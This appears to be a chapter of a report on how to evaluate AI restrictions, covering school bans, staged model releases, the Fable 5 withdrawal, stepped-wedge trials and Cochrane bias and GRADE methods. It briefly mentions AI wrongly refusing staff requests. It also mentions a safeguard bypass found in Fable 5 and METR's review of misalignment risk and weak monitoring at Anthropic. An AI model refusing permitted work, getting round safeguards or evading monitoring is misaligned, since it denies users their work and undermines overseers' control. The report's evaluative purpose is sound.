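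### Bans that researchers could evaluate

In September 2026, New York City's school district announced a ban on generative AI use by elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles's announced a moratorium for all pupils, Education Week reported. Studying these bans could show whether restricting access at school improves learning, which the Turkish trial of AI tutors could not test.

Researchers could compare the change in New York's test results with the change in other districts in the state whose pupils take the same tests, or with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several of those districts. They should use tests that pupils sit without AI. Homework marks could fall after a ban because fewer pupils hand in a chatbot's work, even if those pupils are learning more.

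If only one or two districts are under a ban, a new reading programme or a change of teachers could explain a difference in results. Researchers would also need to ask pupils how much they use AI at home. If pupils use AI for an hour less each week at school and an hour more at home, researchers would learn little from unchanged test results about whether AI harms learning.

Limits on minors' use of chatbots raise similar problems. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. Researchers could compare changes in loneliness or self-harm among users aged 16 and 17 with changes among those aged 18 and 19. They would have to keep following teenagers who moved to another chatbot and identify those who had lied about their age. The company's count of conversations with minors would mostly show whether the limit was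 in place.

A more direct test for the image service began in December 2026, when a European Union ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Researchers could compare the number of victims in EU countries with the number in similar countries outside, if both have records from before the ban. They would also need to record how strictly each country enforces the ban, so that if the number of victims doesn't fall, they can tell whether the ban failed or nobody enforced it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has.

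## Staged access: driving licences and AI releases

Unlike most bans and blocks, staged access lets some people in before others, so researchers have two groups to compare, at least for a while. Graduated driving licences, for example, lift the limits on new drivers step by step, and Cochrane's reviewers concluded that these licences reduce crashes.

### How graduated licences affected crashes

A graduated licence has three stages. Learners may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. In the middle stage they may drive alone but not, for example, late at night or with a group of friends. After that they get a full licence.

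*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None was a randomized trial. The studies compared the crash rates of whole populations before and after a new licensing law, compared places with and without such a law, or did both.

The reviewers illustrate their calculations with figures from Nova Scotia in Canada. After the new licence came in, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. But crashes among people aged 25 and over also fell, by 13%, so the reviewers applied difference-in-differences to the percentages and attributed only the other 21 percentage points to the new licence.

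After such adjustments, the median fall in crashes per head among 16-year-olds was 11% in the first year (six studies, range 6% to 29%) and 15.5% in later years (five studies, range 8% to 27%). The review's abstract gives 15.5% as the first-year figure, apparently by mistake. Without the adjustments, the median first-year fall was 26%, but that figure comes from a somewhat different set of studies.

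Russell and colleagues did not pool the results because the programmes, outcomes and methods varied too much. They also describe this kind of study as one of the weaker designs. Five of the studies had no comparison group. Teenagers often rushed to get licences just before a new law took effect, which distorted the figures around the change. In some places, crashes may already have been falling. The reviewers could not tell which limits on new drivers mattered most.

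They still concluded that graduated licences work, because the falls in crashes were consistent, came after the laws and had a plausible explanation. There was also a plausible reason to expect bed rest to work, so the consistency across many places is the better argument. That argument is slightly weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports falls in every jurisdiction, but in one programme, adjusted first-year crashes per licensed driver rose by 27%. The results also include an adjusted fall in fatal crashes of 110%, which is impossible. Subtracting the percentage change for older drivers from the change for young drivers can produce such a figure if crashes among older drivers rise. Dividing the after-to-before crash ratio for young drivers by the ratio for older drivers avoids the problem, and in Nova Scotia it gives a fall of 24% instead of 21%.

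Part of the benefit came from keeping teenagers off the road. Where the reviewers could compare the two directly, crashes fell less per licensed driver than per head of population. For example, if a tenth fewer teenagers get licences and those who drive crash a tenth less often, crashes per head fall by 19%. Crashes also fell less among all teenagers than among 16-year-olds alone. This could be because the limits mostly affect the youngest drivers, or because they only postpone some crashes. A staged AI release might likewise prevent misuse or only delay it.

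A later meta-analysis, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, pooled five studies of graduated licences and found a risk ratio for crashes of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.88). It rated this evidence as low quality.

In an earlier review, in 1999, Foss could reach no firm conclusion because researchers had evaluated only one full programme, in New Zealand, where injury crashes had fallen by 7% to 8%. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of reviews, lists Foss's result as "No reduction" in crashes, which wrongly presents a lack of evidence as evidence of failure. In 2011, Russell and colleagues could be more confident because researchers had studied the licences in many more places.

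### Why researchers could evaluate the licences

The police and hospitals already recorded crashes, so researchers did not have to find the victims themselves. In Australia, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) linked Queensland's licensing records to police records of crashes. Such records have faults. For example, Nova Scotia raised the minimum damage for reporting a crash from $500 to $1,000, which would lower the count at every age. Comparison with older drivers helps to correct for this.

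States also introduced the licences at different times, and four of the studies used data from 43 or 48 American states. A recession or safer cars could explain a fall in one state, but probably not falls that began in each state soon after its own law. By 2011 every state except North Dakota had a full three-stage system, which left almost no states for comparison.

Finally, someone who cannot get one AI model can often use another, but a 16-year-old who may not drive at night cannot get a licence without that limit elsewhere. The teenager could still break the law or ask an older friend to drive.

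Researchers can randomize additions to a law even when the law itself applies to everyone. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a trial in Pennsylvania that will assign 999 learners to professional training behind the wheel, online training in spotting hazards, or an unrelated online course. All will go through the same graduated licensing system. An AI developer could similarly keep its basic access rules and randomize an extra requirement, such as safety training for early users.

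### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version to the public in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, while selected research groups studied the risks. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show that the delay helped, because nobody had measured misuse of a similar model released all at once. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

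Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix its flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. A week later, it released the related model Fable 5 to the public, so the newer partners had little time to prepare, though the public version had safeguards against hacking.

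The best published result comes from Mozilla. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. Some of the difference could come from a more thorough search, but Mozilla fixed these flaws before the public had access to a model of this kind.

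Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of repairs to 97, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs to 629, or 12%. The share known to be repaired doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Some reports may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know of every repair. The totals also include flaws found by other Claude models, so they don't show the effect of early access to Mythos Preview alone.

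Outsiders have found it hard to check the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic says that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared two of the company's records after about five months and found 421 repaired flaws in one and 202 in the other. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws.

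The number of repaired flaws is a surrogate outcome, because attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. For the first half of 2026, it reports evidence of attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. That is a rate of 0.8%, but the confidence interval, from about 0.02% to 4.3%, is too wide to show whether these flaws attract more or fewer attacks than others.

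None of these figures shows how many attacks early access prevented. To find out, researchers would have to compare break-ins at Anthropic's partners with break-ins at organisations that had to wait. The comparison would be fair only if those organisations were as important and well protected as the partners, because Anthropic chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked and required them to meet security standards.

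### GPT-5.6 and early access for the government

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners before a general release planned for the following weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the limit, and that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

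In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to use the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work. Trusted partners are suitable for the second test, but they are the people least likely to misuse a model, so a preview with few incidents is weak evidence of how the public will behave. A study of graduated licences would have the same problem if only careful drivers could apply.

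OpenAI also objected to making such limits permanent, because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems. A delay could therefore cause some break-ins while preventing others. No published study seems to have compared the two effects.

The request came while the government was developing a more general system. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to create a framework for early access. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release, Fortune (2026) reports. The government could then test the models' abilities and safeguards. Thirty days may be enough for testing but is probably too short for repairs. About 45 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the company knew of repairs to only 6% of the flaws it had reported in open-source software.

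Reviewers would need to know which models the government tested, what it found and what the developers changed as a result. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Even with complete test reports, reviewers could not tell whether early access reduced harm unless some comparable models were released without it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

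A natural experiment is an event that researchers didn't plan but can use for a comparison because it changes who gets an intervention. The US government may have created one in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both for all customers to comply. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

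The start of the withdrawal was unusually sudden. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Californian time on 12 June and an error message at 6:59. If a measure of people's work or of attacks had changed within hours, there would have been few plausible explanations other than the withdrawal.

Researchers have little normal use of Fable 5 to compare with the period after its withdrawal, because it had been public for only three days and many people were probably just trying it out. 9to5Mac also reports that new sessions ran on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, so researchers can use the withdrawal to study only what Fable 5 added to the models that remained.

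Fable 5 also returned with a new filter. The government had acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks this method in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. If hacking or legitimate work changed after 1 July, the cause could be the model's return, the new filter or both.

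Despite these problems, the withdrawal could provide evidence on lost work. Researchers would need daily records of each customer's work with any AI model from May to July. They could then compare programmers who had switched to Fable 5 in its first three days with similar programmers who had not, and see whether the first group's output fell further after 12 June. They should measure output by finished tasks or accepted code, for example, rather than by the number of messages, which could rise because a weaker model needs more attempts.

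Evidence on harm would be much harder to get. Researchers would need to know when attackers broke in, rather than when victims noticed, and have some sign of which model the attackers had used. The withdrawal lasted less than 19 days, but half of all exploited flaws see their first confirmed attack more than 80 days after publication, according to figures Joos reports. Attacks prepared with Fable 5 in June could therefore easily have happened in August. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, so attackers had substitutes for at least these flaws.

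The return of Mythos 5 is slightly more promising. The government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while others had to wait. Researchers could compare how many flaws each group repaired in the meantime. But the government did not choose the first group at random. The order also had not affected Anthropic's other models, so some organisations may have gone back to Mythos Preview. There seems to be no published study of the withdrawal.

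### A stepped-wedge trial with four groups

Anthropic could have learned more from its second group of partners by giving them access in stages, in an order drawn by lot, until all had it. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial. A lottery is also a fair way to choose between organisations with an equal claim to access.

Suppose 4,000 companies want early access to a model that finds flaws in software. Researchers randomly divide them into four groups of 1,000 and count the break-ins in each group for five months. In the table, bold marks the months when a group had access.

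| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | **38** | **36** | **34** | **32** |
| B | 60 | 58 | **46** | **44** | **42** |
| C | 40 | 38 | 36 | **24** | **22** |
| D | 50 | 48 | 46 | 44 | **32** |

When group A gets access in month 2, its monthly break-ins drop by 12, while those in each of the three groups still waiting drop by 2. The effect of access is the difference, or 10 fewer break-ins per group per month. The effect is the same for groups B, C and D when they get access. Comparing only the average in month 1 (50 break-ins) with the average in month 5 (32) would overstate the effect as 18, because it would include the decline of 2 a month that was happening without access.

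Researchers would combine all 20 figures in one model:

Yᵢⱼ = Gᵢ + Tⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is the number of break-ins in group i in month j. Gᵢ is the group's usual level, and Tⱼ is the change that all groups share in that month. Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the group has access and 0 if not, so θ is the effect of access, here −10. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is random variation.

The table leaves out random variation to make the pattern clear. With real counts of this size, the confidence interval for θ would run from about 20 fewer break-ins to no change. Even 4,000 companies would barely be enough to detect the effect, and a trial for rarer harms would have to be far larger.

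The design also assumes that access works as well in the first month as in later ones. If companies get better at using the model over time, break-ins in groups A, B and C will still be falling when group D gets access in month 5, and subtracting their fall from D's will understate the benefit. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing more months between steps and recording how long each group has had access.

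### Risks that reach every group

A stepped-wedge trial can measure effects that stay within each group. These include break-ins that a company prevents by repairing its own systems, files that an AI agent deletes by mistake, and time that staff lose when an AI wrongly refuses their requests. The trial cannot measure the effect of a leak or an attack that reaches everybody.

If someone in group A leaked the AI model in month 2, and criminals used it to cause 30 extra break-ins a month in every group, each figure in the table from month 2 onwards would rise by 30, but the differences between the groups would stay the same. The statistical model would include the extra break-ins in Tⱼ, the change that all groups share, and would still estimate that access prevents 10 per group. That estimate would be correct for a single group's access. But by month 5 the average group would have 62 break-ins,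 compared with 42 if nobody had ever had the AI model. Researchers would notice the jump in month 2, but could not tell from the trial whether the leak or something else had caused it.

Benefits can spread in the same way. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the new version is safer, including companies still waiting for the AI model. If group A's repairs protected all four groups equally, the trial would show no benefit from them. This is a serious limitation for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic chose partners so that their repairs would protect other people.

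The image service could use a stepped-wedge trial if it planned to open its photo-editing function one region at a time. Researchers would count the people in each region who became the subject of a fake nude. Users often target people they know, such as classmates, so many victims would live in the same region as the user. But people in the waiting regions could hide their location or ask friends elsewhere to make the images, which would make the function look less harmful than it is. Four regions would also be too few for convincing evidence. The service could open them in only 24 different orders, so a test that compared the real result with the results under every other order could not produce a p-value below one in 24.

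To measure harms that affect everyone, researchers would have to compare whole releases, some staged and some not, as road safety researchers compared whole states. A developer that released four major models a year would take five years to reach 20 releases, and by then its newest model would have little in common with its first.

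## Judging bias, combining results and rating certainty

The evidence on AI restrictions ranges from a randomized trial in a Turkish school to two samples of Grok's images taken about two weeks apart. Reviewers of such studies must judge how badly flaws could have distorted each result and whether any of the results should be averaged together. Cochrane recommends the RoB 2 tool for judging bias in randomized trials and ROBINS-I for other studies. Its reviewers then use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on an outcome.

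### Bias in randomized trials

*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers apply the RoB 2 tool to a single result, such as the effect of a warning on fraud losses, rather than to a whole trial. The reviewers answer mostly factual questions in five areas, and an algorithm uses their answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. They can overrule the proposed judgement if they explain why.

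The first questions are whether the order of assignment was random and whether anyone could foresee the next assignment. If a company's account managers knew which customers would get a new filter next, they could steer troublesome ones away from it, and the filter would seem to reduce abuse. Su and colleagues' comparison between thinking and merely waiting would do badly on these questions, because they recruited the waiting group later instead of randomizing people into it.

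Reviewers then look for departures from the planned treatment. Most reviews estimate the effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they stick to it, because assignment is what a policy controls. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 users to a block on editing photographs of real people and another 1,000 to no block, and 100 users in each group want fake nudes. All 100 succeed without the block, and 70 succeed with it by switching to another app. If the researchers count everyone in the group they started in, the risk ratio is 0.7. If they drop the 70 for leaving the service, they will find no fake nudes among the other 930 users and wrongly conclude that the block prevented every case.

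This trial would be flawed if unblocked users stopped making fake nudes because they learned from the consent form that the study was about fake nudes, but switching apps is not a flaw.

The third area is missing data, which is most worrying when the outcome affects whose data are missing, as when fraud victims are too embarrassed to answer a survey. The fourth is measurement. Moderators who know an account is under a block may search it less carefully for abuse. The laboratory trial of biology novices avoided this problem because the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. Finally, reviewers check whether the researchers chose their analysis before they saw the results. Otherwise, a company that tracked complaints, image removals and police reports could publish only the measure that fell.

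The overall risk of bias is at least as high as the risk in the worst area. The waiting comparison would be at high risk even if Su and colleagues had done everything else perfectly, while their comparison between the two randomized groups could still be at low risk. Concerns in several areas can also add up to high risk.

### Bias in other studies

*Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*, by Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, tells reviewers of observational studies to start by describing a "target trial", a hypothetical randomized trial of the same interventions in the same people. For Grok, the target trial might assign half of the countries where X operates to the new limits and count sexual images of each country's residents, on all services, for six months. AI Forensics' samples fell short of this trial because they had no group without the limits, covered only Grok's public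 account on X, and ended within a week of the first limit.

Reviewers also list the likely confounders in their protocol. A confounder is something that affects both the harm and who gets the restriction, or when. For the image service, the list would include public interest in the tool and police investigations. The reviewers then answer questions about seven sources of bias:

| Source of bias | Question | AI example |
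|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Did something else affect both the restriction and the harm? | X limited Grok during a surge of abuse that might have faded anyway |
| Selection of participants | Did the restriction affect who was in the study? | Researchers follow only users who are still active a month after a block and miss those who left for another app |
| Classification | Did the researchers know who was under the restriction? | They count all of Grok as restricted from 9 January, although its website stayed open |
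| Departures from the plan | Did the restriction operate as intended? | A filter stops working and nobody notices |
| Missing data | Could the missing cases change the result? | Fontana and colleagues had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available |
| Measurement | Did the restriction change how people detect or report the harm? | Publicity about a block encourages more victims to come forward |
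| Choice of result | Could the researchers have picked the result they liked? | They try five comparison countries and publish the one with the clearest effect |

The unnoticed filter failure is plausible. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. An observational study from those months would have tested a weaker safeguard than the one the company thought it was running.

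Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* describes a revision, released in 2025, that adds algorithms like those of RoB 2 and covers "immortal time". This is a period in which one group could not have suffered the harm because of how the researchers defined the groups. Suppose companies wait their turn for early access to a security model, and a study puts any company that suffers a break-in while waiting in the group without access. No company in the group with access can then have had a break-in during the wait, so early access will look protective even if the model is useless. The tool's developers posted a further draft on 30 November 2025, according to *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool*, so reviewers should state which version they used.

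Reviewers judge each result to be at low, moderate, serious or critical risk of bias. Cochrane advises against using results at critical risk in any analysis, though reviewers can list them in a separate table. AI Forensics' comparison would probably be at critical risk as a test of X's limits, because it doesn't separate the limits' effect from the effects of everything else that happened that fortnight.

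### Developers that test their own safeguards

Reviewers can judge only the results they can find. Reporting bias occurs when the content of a result affects whether or how anyone publishes it. Suppose 20 companies each run a trial of a warning that does nothing. Each trial has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one will is about 40%. If only companies with good results publish, reviewers could find one successful trial and no failures, and they might find nothing wrong with that trial when they assess it with RoB 2.

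The danger is greater for AI than for bed rest, because developers test their own safeguards, hold the data and choose what to release. A series of reviews by the AI evaluator METR shows what can be missing from the public record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the redacted version of an internal document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the internal version for METR. It covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

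Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer who read only the public report could have overrated the monitoring and then credited it with keeping the risk low. Doctors made a similar mistake when they prescribed bed rest to women who would mostly have reached full term anyway. The mistake matters more for AI because the next model may be able to cause harm that the same safeguards cannot prevent.

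Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But people who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has vetoed others, so a right of veto can bias the record even if each published review is accurate.

METR later got more access and the right to disclose that redactions had taken place. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible and could apply to either flattering or embarrassing evidence, but outsiders cannot check which kind was redacted. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so reviewers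 at least know that the missing results exist.

Selective wording can mislead readers even when a company publishes the result. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's statement about how much AI had accelerated its research. In the public version, Anthropic said the increase was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been correct, but most readers would not have guessed 1.97 from it. Reviewers should ask for the estimate and its interval, particularly when a company reports only that a result is above or below a threshold.

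Outside reviewers can sometimes get published reports corrected. After examining an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said in May that it expected the company to update the public version in line with their discussions.

Medical reviewers can also compare a published trial with its registration to see whether any registered outcome is missing. Reviewers of AI safety tests can rarely do this. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or refute.

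Academic papers also leave results out. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, the choice of which AI model or part of a model handles a request. Some routers blend the work of several components instead of choosing one. Almost half of the papers on blending did not report its effect on computation. Of those that did, 43% found a saving, which is only 22% of all the papers on blending. Papers in named journals and conferences were also somewhat more likely than preprints to report better quality (79% compared with 74%), as you would expect if editors prefer positive results.

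Reviewers of AI restrictions should ask developers for every test they ran, including tests of safeguards they abandoned. If reviewers know that a study is missing, they can check how much it might change the result. For example, if a published trial found that a warning halved fraud and an unpublished trial of the same precision found no effect, the pooled risk ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.5.

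### When an average is meaningless

Reviewers may pool results if the studies tested much the same restriction, compared it with much the same alternative and measured the same outcome. Two studies of "restrictions on photo editing" might both count the people who become the subject of a fake nude, but test different restrictions. In study A, the service blocked all editing of real people on its website and app. In study B, the service blocked requests containing words such as "undress", and only on its website.

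| Study | Risk ratio (confidence interval) | Logarithm of the ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full block | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.74) | −0.6931 | 0.2 | 25 |
| B: word filter | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.34) | 0.0953 | 0.1 | 100 |

With each weight equal to 1/(standard error)², the weighted average is:

(25 × −0.6931 + 100 × 0.0953) / (25 + 100) = −0.0624

Converted back, this is a risk ratio of 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.12. A regulator who saw only that figure would conclude that restrictions on photo editing make little difference, although the full block halved the number of victims. The figure averages the effects of a full block and a word filter, so it doesn't measure the effect of any restriction that a company offers. It also depends on which study was more precise. If the standard errors were swapped, the same two risk ratios would give a pooled figure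 of 0.59.

Reviewers can measure such disagreement with I², the estimated share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Here it is 92%. They could switch to a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. This would give the two studies almost equal weight and produce a ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.64. The wider interval reflects the disagreement, but 0.76 still does not describe the effect of either restriction. It is better to report the results for the full block and the word filter separately.

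Pooling is even riskier with observational studies. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, warn that confounding and other biases vary from study to study, which makes the results differ more. For example, the two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban reached opposite conclusions about less experienced programmers. Averaging their results might suggest that the ban had no effect, which neither team found. If every study has the same bias, pooling narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

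When reviewers can't pool results, they can list each study's effect with its confidence interval and risk of bias, and group the studies by version of the restriction. If the studies don't report comparable effects, reviewers may have to count how many found an improvement. Mai and colleagues did this because their studies used different tests and baselines. They warn that the counts overstate the benefits, since the researchers in each study chose their own baseline and good results are more likely to be published. The tally of bed rest outcomes shows another way such counts can mislead.

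### How GRADE works

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, so the evidence on one restriction might be of moderate certainty for lost time and of very low certainty for fraud. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I may start both at high, but they normally take at least two levels off observational studies for confounding and selection, so the final rating tends to be the same.

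Schünemann and colleagues give five reasons to lower a rating. The first is risk of bias, which reviewers have already judged with RoB 2 or ROBINS-I. The second is inconsistency, as when withholding answers protects pupils' learning in one trial and holds students back in another. The third is indirectness, which means that the people, restriction or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question. It affects nearly all laboratory tests of AI, which count refusals or solved tasks instead of victims. The fourth is imprecision, as in the invented fraud trial, whose interval ran from a large benefit to a moderate harm. The fifth is reporting bias. A serious concern usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two.

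Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence from observational studies. They can do so when the effect is large, because modest confounding is unlikely to explain it. By convention, they can raise the rating by one level for a risk ratio below 0.5 and by two for a ratio below 0.2. They can also raise it for a dose-response pattern, for example if countries with stricter blocks have fewer victims, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect. If reports of fake nudes fall after a block even though publicity has made victims more willing to report them, the true fall is probably larger. But reviewers should normally raise a rating only if they had no serious reason to lower it.

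### Rating the evidence on Grok

The protocol for the image service covers non-consensual sexual images from any AI service. The best available before-and-after figure comes from AI Forensics, which found people in minimal attire in 53% of Grok's images before X's limits and in fewer than 10% around the time the limits took effect. The ratio of these shares is below 0.10/0.53, or 0.19, which is low enough to count as a very large effect. If X's limits caused a fall that large, the certainty of the evidence would rise two levels, from low to high.

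A jump of two levels should not depend on a few percentage points. If the first share had been 50%, three points lower, a fall to 10% would have given a ratio of exactly 0.2, which is on the threshold and not below it. Chance could matter as much. If the second sample had contained 500 images, 49 of them showing people in minimal attire, the ratio would be 0.18, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.24, which extends past the threshold. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats images that the same user requested as independent.

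Confounding is a better reason not to upgrade the rating. Boredom or fear of investigators could explain the fall, and X announced its main restriction only on the day the second sample ended. These doubts alone lower the rating from low to very low.

The outcome is also indirect, because an image of someone in minimal attire may show an invented person, or a user who asked for a picture of themselves. It also covers only one account, so it is a poor measure of the total on all services. Suppose Grok's public account made a third of all non-consensual sexual images, and X's limits prevented 81% of those. Without displacement, the total would fall by 27%. If users made half of the prevented images elsewhere, it would fall by about 14%, a ratio of 0.86. The effect on one account could therefore be very large while the effect specified in the protocol is too small to raise the certainty rating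 by even one level.

The certainty that X's limits reduced non-consensual sexual images overall is therefore very low. A reviewer could reasonably give a slightly higher rating, low, to the narrower claim that some measure by X, announced or not, reduced such images on Grok's public account. Users losing interest would probably not have been enough to cut the share by more than four fifths in a fortnight, and after 14 January Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis.

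### Ratings for each kind of restriction

Low ratings are common even where AI researchers have published thousands of papers. Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE for their review of routing and rated every claim that one approach performs better than another as low or very low. No standard tool exists for judging bias in papers on machine-learning methods, so they built their own and judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias. Only a quarter of the papers gave repeated runs or intervals for their main comparisons, so readers often could not tell a real improvement from luck. According to the review's methods section, ratings for comparative claims start at low, but according to a table caption, ratings for all claims start at high. This inconsistency makes little difference to the result.

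The table below rates the evidence that each AI restriction reduces the harm named beside it. Many laboratory tests show convincingly that filters change what a model does, but they add little to these ratings, which concern harm to people. The evidence on graduated driving licences does not raise the rating for staged access, because AI users may be able to get unrestricted access from a competitor, an option drivers don't have.

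| Restriction | Harm | Best evidence | Main reasons for the rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restriction: limits on sexual images | Non-consensual sexual images from any service | AI Forensics' samples before and around the time of X's limits | Confounding; indirect outcome; unmeasured displacement | Very low |
| Capability restriction: filters and removal of training material | Break-ins and outbreaks | Laboratory tests with and without the restriction | Tests count answers or solved tasks; attackers may persist or switch models | Very low |
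| Capability restriction: a tutor that withholds answers | Pupils learn less | Randomized trials in Turkey and the United States | Conflicting results; different kinds of hints; no check on use at home | Low |
| Staged access: early release to security teams | Break-ins | Repairs to Firefox before the public had a comparable model | No comparison of break-ins; repairs are a surrogate outcome | Very low |
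| Mandatory friction: delay or reflection before AI help | Mistakes and lost learning | Several small randomized trials | Wide intervals; conflicting results; delays of different lengths | Low |
| Mandatory friction: approval of payments or confirmation of consent | Fraud and fake nudes | No study found | Nothing to assess | No rating |

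## Deciding when a review finds no proof of benefit

For every restriction in the table above, the evidence that it reduces harm is low-certainty at best, but companies and governments still have to decide whether to use it. Almost everyone agrees that evidence should guide these decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* finds this principle in directives from two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation. People disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing, especially whether those who want a restriction must first show that it works.

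### The case for a higher bar

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a government restriction needs a stronger justification if it targets harm that is only anticipated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a restriction has, the stronger the justification it needs.

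Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on the release of AI models have large downsides and achieve little. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. A limit on the best models therefore delays the spread of their capabilities by only a few months, unless the government also restricts open-weight models and access to capable models in general. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack whatever tool the attacker uses. Their examples include finding flaws in the software of hospitals and schools, and screening orders for synthetic biological material.

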